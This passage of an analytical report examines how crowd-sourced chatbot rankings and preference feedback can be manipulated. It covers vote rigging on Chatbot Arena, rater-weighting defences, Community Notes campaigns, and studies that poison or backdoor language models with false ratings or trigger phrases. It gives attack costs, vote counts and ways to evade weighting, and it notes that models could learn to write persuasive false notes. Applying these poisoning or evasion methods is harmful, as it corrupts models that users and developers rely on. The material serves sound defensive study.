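To validate the test, Chiang and colleagues picked out 25 users by hand whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" a hundred times. They compared these with 25 randomly chosen users who had cast at least 50 votes and whose prompts looked normal. With α at 10%, the results were:

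| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The test therefore caught 52% of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged 4% of the normal ones. Chiang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure matches the test's precision, since 13 of the 14 users it flagged were anomalous. A true positive rate usually means the share of anomalous users caught, which was 13 of 25. The researchers found that the anomalous users the test missed didn't always behave abnormally.

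The high precision depends on half the sample being anomalous. If only 1% of a site's users were anomalous, a test with the same error rates would flag 52 anomalous users and 396 normal ones out of every 10,000, so nearly 90% of flags would be mistakes. The estimates are also rough because each group had only 25 people. A false-alarm rate of 4% in this sample is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 20%.

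The researchers also chose the anomalous users for their strange prompts, even though the test uses only votes. Among BlenderBot 3's users, bad messages poorly predicted bad ratings. The validation covers careless or frivolous users better than people who try to manipulate a ranking.

### Departing from the crowd

A flag means that a user's votes differ from past votes on the same models, but it doesn't show why. The test compares votes on the same pair of models without accounting for what users asked, and the better model often depends on the question. Chiang and colleagues had a language model judge GPT-4 against Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games and 53.3% on film recommendations. A user who votes honestly but asks only about films will choose Llama 2 much more often than the average voter does, and could look anomalous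 as a result.

Careful voters can also disagree with the majority. When graduate students fact-checked a sample of answers, they agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to ordinary voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. So a user who looks everything up will sometimes be in the minority because the majority is wrong. Joint estimation of labels and reliability would have the same problem when most raters make the same error.

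The test also needs several votes from each user, and most users cast too few. If the five checks fall at different points, a user with three votes has only a 14% chance of being checked. The test can't identify users reliably either, because it treats each IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) as one user. Hundreds of people in an office or university may share an address, and one person may use several. Votes from a group that controls many accounts may therefore appear as many separate records, each too short to judge. If the voting history already contains false votes, the standard for normal voting shifts towards them.

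### How many votes could move a ranking

Two teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024 that its rankings could be manipulated, and published their results in 2025. Working offline, both teams added simulated false votes to about 1.7 million past votes and recalculated the rankings. Both also showed that software could often recognise which model had written an answer, even though the models were anonymous.

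Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated vote manipulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. An attacker needed about 320 to 1,240 votes to raise a top-five model by one place, and about 3,100 to raise the fifth-placed model to first. Models near the bottom had fewer genuine votes, and raising one of them by four places took only 381.

An attacker has to start far more conversations than the number of useful votes suggests, because the site picks the models and seldom offers the one the attacker wants. The simulated attacker had to start 45,000 conversations to get the 696 useful votes that moved the second-placed model to first. That much traffic is easier to notice than 696 votes. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found more efficient strategies, which could improve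 a model's rank with hundreds of new votes in total. In an idealised setting, 20,000 false votes raised models by about ten places on average.

These figures show how sensitive the rankings were, but they aren't evidence that anyone exploited that sensitivity. Arena's developers, some of whom worked on the study with Huang and colleagues, said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. A more recent paper, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), again found that strategic voting could manipulate rankings built from Arena data, and that the choice of prompts and of models entered could too. Its dataset was smaller than the full leaderboard's, so changing the full leaderboard would probably take more votes. None of the three teams attacked the live site, so their results don't measure how well its defences work together.

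### What defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues doubt that any defence could stop someone rich enough to hire large numbers of real people, so they judge defences by how much they raise the price of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number allowed per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The three prices are for an account, a single action, and the software that recognises the target model. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so almost the whole cost is the software, at about $440. The platform has always had some defences, so this is a lower bound on the cost of attacking the real site.

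Requiring a login raises the price of an account because each one needs its own e-mail address, phone number or social media profile. A rate limit lowers m, so an attacker needs more accounts. If every account could start 50 conversations, the attack that needed 45,000 conversations would require 900 accounts, which would add $900 to its cost if each account cost a dollar. A challenge such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, raises the price of every action.

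The most expensive obstacle for attackers in Huang and colleagues' analysis is a rule that rejects or discounts prompts the site has seen before. They estimate that each new prompt costs $2.20 to prepare, so 45,000 would cost $99,000. This estimate may be too high, since the simulated attacks by Min and colleagues still had an effect on prompts that were new to their software. The rule would also do less to stop a company from promoting its own model, because the company may recognise the model's answers even to new prompts.

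These defenses also burden honest users. Some may leave if they have to log in, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently. They suggest setting the rate limit within the range of ordinary use, such as at the median, but a limit at the median would restrict about half of honest users.

Both teams also tested defences that look at voting patterns. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely an ordinary voter would be to cast each user's whole sequence of votes, and flagged users whose sequence was too unlikely. This caught crude attackers but not those who had studied the public rankings. They then tried adding random noise to the published scores, so that attackers would have a less accurate idea of normal voting. More noise improved detection, but it also put more models in the wrong order on the leaderboard.

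Min and colleagues found that temporarily suspending users who gave the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but suspensions would do little about more varied voting. Their last defence, a form of per-example filtering, ignored who voted and discarded any vote for a model that was a clear underdog based on existing scores. At its strictest setting, it discarded votes against models expected to win more than 70% of the time, and reduced the best attacks' gain from nine or ten places to six or seven.

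The strict filter gives only modest protection and has a serious side effect, because it also discards honest votes. Suppose one model wins 75% of honest votes against another. The filter discards the other 25%, so in the new data the favourite wins every time and its lead grows. If the favourite later gets worse, the filter will discard the votes that show the decline for as long as the old scores keep the favourite above the threshold. A platform using such a filter would have to correct for the missing votes or filter only users it already suspected.

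### What the platform has changed

Before the work with Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena had Cloudflare bot protection, a test for malicious users, and rate limits. By the time they published, it was adding a login and Google's reCAPTCHA. In July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it strengthened the software that reduces the influence of repeated prompts and detects conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

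The main change to voting in 2026 brought in new voters. Arena had begun turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models, and since 12 May it has counted those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in them. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula. For the first, the chance that a user prefers the left-hand answer becomes

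σ(r_left − r_right + c),

where c is the average advantage of being on the left, estimated along with the models' scores. If some people press the left button without reading, this removes much of their average effect, and Arena doesn't have to find out who they are. It works only for habits that many users share, and does nothing about a small group that favours one model.

In June 2026 Arena also launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. It relies less on votes because it ranks agents partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. Users can fake these signals too, though doing so perhaps takes more effort than voting.

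Arena publishes little about how it currently screens voters. Its 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, which limits the influence of a few early voters but doesn't test any of them. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like. Neither document mentions rate limits, login requirements, or whether the 2024 test is still in use.

LMArena also promises outsiders less data to check than it once did. It had committed to publishing all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but in its September 2025 policy it promised only "a fraction of the data" (LMArena, 2025).

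Whether Arena removes flagged users' votes matters to developers who train on its data. Arena says that it removes personal information before sharing the data, but doesn't say whether it removes suspicious votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, each record consists of a prompt, two answers, the names of the two models and the vote. A developer who receives records in that form can't tell which votes came from the same person, so can't repeat Arena's test or give any user less weight.

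## Giving raters unequal weight in preference training

A developer who knows which preference pairs came from the same person can give some people more influence over training than others without excluding anyone. Applying the weights is simple arithmetic, but deciding how much weight each person deserves is harder.

### How a weight changes training

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot itself, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The loss is

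L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | q) / π_ref(y_w | q)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | q) / π_ref(y_l | q)) ) ].

Here q is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. The chatbot in training writes answer y with probability π_θ(y | q), and a frozen copy from before this training writes it with probability π_ref(y | q). The number β sets how closely training keeps the chatbot to that copy, and E is the average over all pairs. The function σ is from the Bradley–Terry formula, and β log(π_θ/π_ref) replaces an answer's score.

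Let m be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. To weight a comparison, the developer multiplies its term by a number s, which gives −s log σ(m). The gradient, which tells training how to change the model's parameters, becomes

−s β σ(−m) [∇ log π_θ(y_w | q) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | q)].

A rater's weight changes the size of each training update but not its direction. The size also depends on the factor σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start, when the chatbot and its copy are identical. The factor falls to 0.12 once the chatbot favours the rater's choice by 2, and rises to 0.88 if it favours the other answer by 2. DPO therefore makes its largest updates on the labels that conflict most with what the chatbot favours, and these will often include false labels. A weight of 0.25 would reduce the factor of 0.88 to 0.22.

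Weights matter most when raters disagree about the same two answers. If raters who prefer answer A have a total weight of W_A, and those who prefer B have W_B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(W_A/W_B). With eight helpers for A and two trolls for B, all weighted equally, that gap is 1.4. Reducing each troll's weight to 0.25 doubles the gap to 2.8. But if a troll is the only person who has compared two answers, there is no other label to counter the false one, so the model still learns it, only more slowly.

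### Weighting by agreement

Jingyi Huang, Ruohan Zong and colleagues present a weighted form of DPO, called reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a July 2026 preprint. RGPO is for datasets in which several annotators judge the same pair of answers. It starts with Dawid and Skene's model, extended to three labels (A is better, B is better, or they tie). For each annotator, a three-by-three table gives the estimated chance of choosing each label for each true state. The annotator's reliability score, r, is the average of the three chances of being correct.

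RGPO then takes the most probable label for each comparison and drops the comparison if that label is a tie. For the rest, it measures how far the reliable annotators agreed:

1. Ignore annotators who voted for a tie, and divide each remaining annotator's r by the sum of their scores.
2. Add up the shares of those who chose A to get P_A, and of those who chose B to get P_B.
3. Calculate the consistency, c = 1 + P_A log₂ P_A + P_B log₂ P_B, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 for an even split.
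4. Set the weight of the comparison to s = ½(tanh(c/λ) + 1), where λ is 1 by default. A larger λ makes the weights more equal.

Suppose two annotators with reliability scores of 0.8 and 0.7 choose A, and a third with a score of 0.5 chooses B. Assume that each divides their mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels, and that before any votes A and B each have a 40% chance of being better and a tie has 20%. The three possibilities then compare as follows:

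A: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.056

B: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.003

Tie: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.00075

There is a 94% probability that A is the right label. The two annotators who chose A have shares of 0.40 and 0.35, and the one who chose B has 0.25, so P_A is 0.75 and P_B is 0.25. The consistency is 0.19, which gives the comparison a weight of 0.59. It therefore has two-thirds of the influence of a unanimous comparison, which would get 0.88. An evenly split one would get 0.50.

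According to an appendix, the researchers normalised the weights to a range of 0 to 1, but no formula is given. If they stretched the range from 0.50–0.88 to 0–1, the weight in the example would fall to 0.24, so anyone repeating the work would need to check the code.

The weight is assigned to each comparison, not to each rater. If everyone who rates a comparison agrees, c is 1 however unreliable they are, so three sybil accounts that vote together on a comparison nobody else has seen get the maximum weight. A single rater also gets the maximum weight, and in private chats nearly every comparison has only one rater.

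The reliability score also gives too much weight to people who ignore the answers. Their three chances of being correct always add up to 1, whichever buttons they favour, so their average, r, is one-third. That is about half the weight of an average annotator in one of the paper's datasets, where the mean score was 0.646. The log-odds weights in Dawid and Skene's model would be zero for these people.

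### What the weights added

Huang, Zong and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), on two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each judged about four times by annotators from a pool of 227. HelpSteer2's disagreement collection has 11,824 comparisons. The baselines were DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, all trained on labels that weighted every annotator equally.

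The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks on which a language model judges answers against those of an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and one adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. Ten of those 15 were with SimPO, which had performed very poorly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. Llama 3 scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before this training, 6.1% after SimPO, and 26.1% after SimPO with RGPO.

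Gains with DPO were smaller. The researchers also tested the two halves of RGPO separately on Llama 3 and MultiPref:

| Version | Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Consistency weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the inferred labels. These also determine which comparisons are discarded as ties, and the share discarded rose from 12% under equal voting to 29%. Using the weights alone made almost no difference, and adding them to the inferred labels raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.2 points, equivalent to six of its 500 questions.

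Other tests also suggest that the weights matter less than the labels. When the researchers used the raw consistency c as the weight, the length-corrected score fell back to 35.5%, which they attribute partly to smaller updates. The best length-corrected score, 39.1%, came from setting λ to 3, which by the printed formula keeps all weights between 0.50 and 0.66. The Arena-Hard score was highest at λ = 1. The researchers also credit weighting with faster training, but RGPO's 19% reduction in training time matches its 19% reduction in training comparisons.

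HelpSteer2 can't show whether weighting particular annotators helps, because the dataset doesn't identify them. The researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgement on a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but their estimates don't measure any individual's reliability.

The experiments included annotators who disagreed with one another but none who set out to mislead. The paper mentions that the model could represent adversarial labels but does not add any. RGPO might cope well with a few consistent liars among honest annotators, since the model would give them very low reliability scores and count their votes in reverse. It would have more trouble with ordinary chatbot users. Even in MultiPref, where annotators averaged about 184 judgements each, the researchers found that most of those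 with scores below 0.4 had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

### Consistency with oneself

A developer can weight raters by how consistent their own answers are, without comparing them with other raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no settled view, and they borrow tests from survey research. A developer asks a person the same question at two times, in two equivalent wordings, or with the two answers in the opposite order, and counts how often the person's choice stays the same. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings that differ by up to 15 points can count as the same.

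A fourth test checks whether a rater takes consistent positions across different questions about the same value. The developer can average the test results or take the lowest to get a reliability score, then multiply the rater's part of the training loss by that score.

The researchers looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person scored two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. About 17% of the ratings of equivalent PluriHarms prompts differed by more than 30 points.

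Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average, so removing them made the data stricter as well as less noisy. Consistent raters are not necessarily right about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by these tests would produce a better reward model.

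The tests would catch many careless users. Someone who always presses the left-hand button fails when the answers swap places, and someone who clicks at random between two answers repeats their choice only half the time. But someone who deliberately picks the worse answer every time can pass all the tests, because the same answer is still worse when the pair is shown a week later, reworded, or with the sides swapped.

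Such a liar may gain from the weighting. Suppose eight helpers score 0.7, because they sometimes hesitate between similar answers, and two liars score 1. The liars supply 20% of the ratings but have 26% of the weight. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the tests miss people who consistently apply a different meaning of "helpful" from the one intended, but they do not report a test with deliberate liars.

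Self-consistency and agreement checks flag different people. When most raters are honest, an agreement check flags both consistent liars and honest people with unusual views, while a self-consistency check passes both. Self-consistency checks also suit private chats better, because a developer can show users a chatbot answer they received earlier without revealing it to a stranger. However, the developer would have to persuade people who seldom rate anything to rate the same answer twice.

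### Weights for raters who want influence

People may change their ratings if they know that ratings affect their future weight. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who would exaggerate to pull the result towards their own opinion. Each rater gives a probability that one answer is better than the other, and the developer trains on the weighted average. After each round, the developer learns which answer was really better and updates every rater's weight:

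new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error).

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and α sets how severe the penalty is. A rater who believes that answer A has a 70% chance of being better, and reports 70%, has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting gives a rater the highest expected weight in every round.

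They also prove a limit on the developer's regret, which is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single rater, chosen with hindsight. With N raters and T rounds, and a suitable α, regret is at most

3 √(T ln N / 2).

The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. If the developer uses a plain average or the median instead, this regret may not shrink.

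The limit on regret takes a long time to become useful. With 100 raters, it falls below 0.25 per round only after 332 rounds, or more than six years of weekly updates. A developer could keep regret from ever exceeding 0.25 by ignoring the raters and answering 50% every time. The method may learn faster than the limit guarantees, as it did in Hao and Duan's simulations, but those used randomly generated raters and outcomes.

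The assumptions are also demanding. The developer has to find out which answer was better. Hao and Duan suggest learning this from customers' experience, but the developer would then have to decide which customers to trust. Raters must also want to keep as much weight as possible. That fits someone who hopes to influence the system indefinitely, but a saboteur wants weight in order to do damage, even if that means losing it.

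The update rule gives a rough estimate of how long a saboteur would keep influence. In a simulation with five raters, 100 rounds and 50 comparisons per round, the recommended α is about 0.12. Suppose the honest raters have a squared error of 0.1, and an attacker matches them for a while and then gets everything wrong. The attacker starts the sabotage with full influence, and it takes six rounds of wrong answers for that influence to fall by half relative to the honest raters'.

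An attacker who lies selectively loses much less weight. If an attacker reports the exact opposite of the truth on one comparison in 50, and is otherwise as accurate as the honest raters, the attacker's relative weight falls by only about a fifth over all 100 rounds. If the false reports all concern one product or political question, they could dominate the data on it while the attacker's overall record stays respectable.

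A public chatbot would also have to deal with newcomers, which the model leaves out. All weights start at 1 and can only fall. After 100 rounds, an honest rater in this example would have a weight of 0.30, so an attacker who opened a new account with a weight of 1 would have more than three times the rater's influence. Newcomers would have to start with a low weight and earn a higher one.

### Community Notes

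X, formerly Twitter, has run a system of that kind in public since 2021. Contributors to Community Notes write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes, and X displays a note if people who usually disagree find it helpful. To join, contributors need a verified phone number, six months on the platform and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). In 2022, new contributors started with a rating score of zero and could write notes only after they reached five by judging other people's notes well.

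Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the core of the scoring. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n,

where μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the user's general generosity, and f_u · f_n is the part that the match between the user's viewpoint and the note's explains. What remains, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

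Suppose 90% of raters are on one side of a dispute and rate a note 0.5 above their usual level, while the other 10% rate it 0.5 below. The average rating is 0.4 above the usual level, but the raters' viewpoints explain the whole difference, so i_n is about zero. If both sides rate a note 0.3 above their usual level, its i_n is 0.3. A large group that rates according to its viewpoint therefore gains much less influence from its size than it would in an ordinary vote.

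X also scores the raters. An older, undated version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula

rater helpfulness = (k − 10h) / t.

Here t is the number of a person's valid ratings, k is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is the number of notes they called helpful that other raters strongly agreed were harassing or abusive. A rating is valid only if the person gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation and the note ended up as either helpful or not helpful. In most cases, the person must also have rated the note before it first received a status, which prevents people from building a record by agreeing with verdicts that are already public.

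X scores all the notes once, calculates each rater's helpfulness, and then scores the notes again using only people with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness of 0.66 or more. Someone with 18 matches in 20 valid ratings scores 0.9 and stays in. If that person has also rated one abusive note helpful, their score drops to 0.4 and the second round ignores all their ratings. People who have written notes must meet further conditions. X describes the scores as giving more influence to people with a good record, but in this version each person's weight is either 0 or 1, so the method effectively removes users. The thresholds may have changed since.

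#### Coordinated rating

CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a report by a journalism research centre at Columbia University, documents attempts to organise raters. In March 2025 the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as not helpful. The note corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and had earned helpful status about three hours after being proposed. About a day after the request, the note lost that status and X stopped showing it. The researchers found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and another.

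The timing suggests that the campaign may have worked but doesn't prove it. Only contributors can rate notes, and nobody outside X knows how many subscribers were contributors or followed the request. Notes can also lose their status when more people see them and honestly disagree.

Under the rules in the older documentation, such a campaign would have carried little risk for anyone with an established account. A rating that arrives after a note has become helpful still counts towards the note's status but normally doesn't count towards the rater's own record. If the note then drops back to "needs more ratings", as this one did, those ratings never count against the people who gave them. The rule stops people from improving their scores by copying settled verdicts, but it also protects people who try to overturn those verdicts.

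#### Training AI writers on the ratings

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. The models would learn from these ratings, a method the researchers call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft and use those predictions to calculate the draft's expected i_n. This would be the reward, so training would favour notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

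This would give a language model a more robust signal than a simple count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, but it would still reward what raters like. Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write false notes that are persuasive and sound neutral, or that all its notes could become bland and inoffensive. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach. They don't list coordinated rating among the main risks, but a successful campaign would do more harm in such a system, because it would hide one note and teach the model to avoid similar ones.

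*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name RLCF, but for a method whose training signal comes from citations of scientific papers, so its results aren't evidence of whether training on Community Notes ratings works.

### Weighting compared with removal

Weighting keeps some of the information that per-user removal discards, as Soft PURR does in the SafetyMix experiments. This matters most when a low-weight user is the only one who asks about a subject, such as Welsh grammar.

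Little evidence so far shows that weighting raters unequally makes a large difference in preference training. Huang, Zong and colleagues also tried simply dropping the 4% of MultiPref judgements that annotators had themselves marked as unsure or guessed. With Llama 3, this raised plain DPO's Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from full RGPO, though it helped much less on AlpacaEval 2. Dropping such judgements would not help against raters who lie, because they can claim to be confident.

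A low weight also leaves an attacker some influence, which they can increase by submitting more comparisons. At a weight of 0.1, 5,000 comparisons count as much as 500 at full weight. Limiting one account's total influence requires a per-user cap or a reputation rule designed to bound the damage any account can do.

When a system weights raters by their record, people can build a good record and then misuse it. With a threshold like the one in Community Notes, an attacker needs only to stay above 0.66, so a third of their valid ratings can be wrong without penalty. A continuous weight penalizes every detected lie, but the example from Hao and Duan's rule shows that the penalty for a few well-chosen lies can be very small. Weighting recent ratings more heavily would make the penalty faster, but it would also penalize honest raters who have a bad week.

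Weighting can also reduce the influence of an honest minority. Suppose 60 raters prefer short answers and 40 prefer detailed ones, and the developer treats the weighted majority's choice as correct. If raters who disagree with that choice lose 12% of their weight each round, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 40% to 16% in ten rounds, even though everyone answered honestly. The chatbot's answers become shorter, and the raters who wanted detail look unreliable because their weights are low.

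RGPO could have a milder version of this effect, because it assumes that each comparison has one true preference and scores annotators by how often they choose it. It also gives less weight to comparisons on which people disagree, so training concentrates on subjects where people already agree. Huang, Zong and colleagues found that the low-weight comparisons often involved requests for creative writing or personal advice, while factual and mathematical questions tended to get high weights.

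The forum post *Community Notes by X* points out that Community Notes drops users before the final round if they predict the group's decision poorly. That decision is not a simple majority, and notes that remain disputed don't count for or against anyone, so a person can be in the minority on every divisive question and keep a good record. But that record is weak evidence of how honestly they rate notes on those questions. The vast majority of notes never leave "needs more ratings", according to CJR. A rater who is honest about everything else could lie about those notes indefinitely without hurting their record.

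## Small poisoning attacks, and caps on what any user can contribute

A user who lies about one subject and rates everything else honestly can keep a good record under most of the methods described so far. The damage this user can do depends on how many false ratings it takes to change a model's answers. In experiments on small models, a few hundred false ratings were sometimes enough, though mostly when the model had to choose between two prepared answers.

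### What false ratings taught a small model

Many studies of poisoned training data assume an attacker who writes both the prompts and the answers. An ordinary user can choose only the prompt and the rating, because the chatbot writes the answer. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked whether such a user could still teach a chatbot something false. The user can sometimes get the chatbot to write a false statement and then give that answer a good rating.

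The MIT researchers simulated the ratings. They mixed poisoned examples with a public dataset that stood in for ordinary feedback, then trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the result. Most runs used KTO, a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of preference pairs. In some tests the model chose between a poisoned answer and a sound one, and in the others GPT-4o judged its answers to open questions.

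| Poisoned content | Training examples | Test | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 poisoned of 2,000 | Two choices | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack |
| False financial news | 200 poisoned of 2,000 | Two choices | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 poisoned plus 10,000 clean | Two choices | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 poisoned of 2,000 | Two choices | 53% |
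| Insecure code | 200 poisoned of 2,000 | Open question | 60% |
| False facts | Up to 2,000 poisoned of 5,000 | Open question | No clear effect |
| False facts | 5,000 poisoned of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |
| Invented animals, trained with DPO | 200 poisoned of 2,000 | Two choices | 11% |
| Invented animals, trained with DPO | 200 poisoned of 2,000 | Open question | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animals 5% of the time. The attack raised this to 51%, and a stronger version raised it to 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so at 51% the model no longer preferred the truth, and only the stronger attack made it prefer the falsehood. For the financial news, the model chose the false claim 34% of the time even before the attack, because it was already unreliable on such questions.

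The attack mostly failed to plant false facts when tested with the open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Even with half of 10,000 examples poisoned, the model repeated the false facts only 16% of the time. When the researchers put 200 false answers directly into the training data, as someone inside the company might, the model gave the false claim in 93% of open answers. Being unable to write the answers therefore seems to have limited the attacker a great deal. Part of the gap between the open questions and the other kind of test may come from the training, since the researchers used a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one for the open questions.

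Insecure code was the exception, with the model skipping a standard security check in 60% of its open answers after 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training. If they are right, ratings are most dangerous when they reward bad behaviour the model can already produce.

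Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable to those with KTO, but 11% with DPO is far below 51% with KTO. The DPO runs show that the attack works with more than one training method, and suggest that its strength depends heavily on the method.

Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly moved in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would probably miss the change. The researchers did not attack a deployed chatbot or test any filter. They repeated some experiments on a second 7-billion-parameter model but did not train a larger one. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

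### The number of false ratings and their share

In the run with 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, only about 1% of the data was poisoned. The clean examples diluted the attack only slightly, although developers often assume that honest feedback will dilute a few false ratings. Hillel and colleagues propose that ordinary ratings don't cancel the attack because they are about other things and push the model in unrelated directions, while the poisoned examples all push it in the same direction.

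The Bradley–Terry formula also implies that the share of false ratings on a particular subject matters, rather than their share of the whole dataset. If 100 ratings favour a false answer to a question and 20 favour the true one, the false answer leads by the same amount whether the rest of the dataset contains a thousand comparisons or a million, provided that those comparisons have no bearing on the question.

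A low overall percentage of bad feedback therefore doesn't mean the feedback is safe to use. If 99.9% of a million ratings are honest, there are still 1,000 false ones. Those would do little harm if they were spread over thousands of subjects. But 100 of them on a subject that few other people rate would match the number in the financial-news experiment. On a popular subject, there might be thousands of honest ratings to outweigh the same 100.

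The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from text collected on the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase, called a trigger. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

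Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in later training, where they taught Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding clean examples made little difference to the attack's success. But further training on clean data alone gradually weakened a trigger planted during pretraining.

These attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves, which someone rating a chatbot cannot do. They also had an unusually easy target, because an obscure trigger phrase appears in almost no clean text, so the rest of the data doesn't train the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about a well-known company would be harder to implant, because clean text about the company would counteract it.

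*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones could even strengthen the poison's effect on a small model, but only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. When the clean data was general instructions, the model almost never picked up the hidden trait that the poison was meant to teach. When 60% or more of a fixed-size training set was poisoned, the trait appeared no more than 4.9% of the time on average. The experiment did not use ratings, but it gives reason not to assume that any simple rule about dilution holds in general.

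Theory also leaves open how much poisoned data an attack needs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reports that an analysis by Nika and colleagues showed that an attacker may need to add many poisoned preferences to mislead training on a fixed collection of human judgements.

How a developer selects data also affects whether the share matters. These experiments all trained on every poisoned example. Suppose a company instead trains on a random million answers from a pool of 100 million rated answers, 1,000 of which are poisoned. About ten poisoned ratings would reach training, and doubling the honest traffic would halve that number.

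Oversampling removes this protection. Meta needed 100,000 hearts for its enriched training set. A pool of 100 million ordinary messages would contain about that many, so Meta would use every heart, including those given in bad faith.

### Defences tested on related attacks

Nobody appears to have published a test of a defence against the attack that Hillel and colleagues simulated. Tests of defences against related attacks have mostly involved much more poisoned data.

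*TPO* (2026) covers several versions of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels. It reversed between 10% and 40% of the preference pairs in a training set, chosen at random or by the margin between the two answers, and measured how often the trained models ranked clean test pairs correctly. This is a reasonable test of general noise, but average accuracy over many pairs would barely change if a model had learned one false fact. The methods also treat each pair separately and don't use the identity of the person who supplied it.

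*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training data that combines text with other media such as images, estimates how much data to remove. When a quarter of the data was poisoned in one type of attack, it found all the poison but removed half of the dataset, including a third of the clean examples. When half was poisoned, it caught 92% of the poison. A comparison method that was given the true proportion removed the same amount of data but caught only 51%, so knowing the proportion of poison isn't enough to find it. *TraceGuard* could also miss small sets of poisoned examples, the kind a few determined users would produce.

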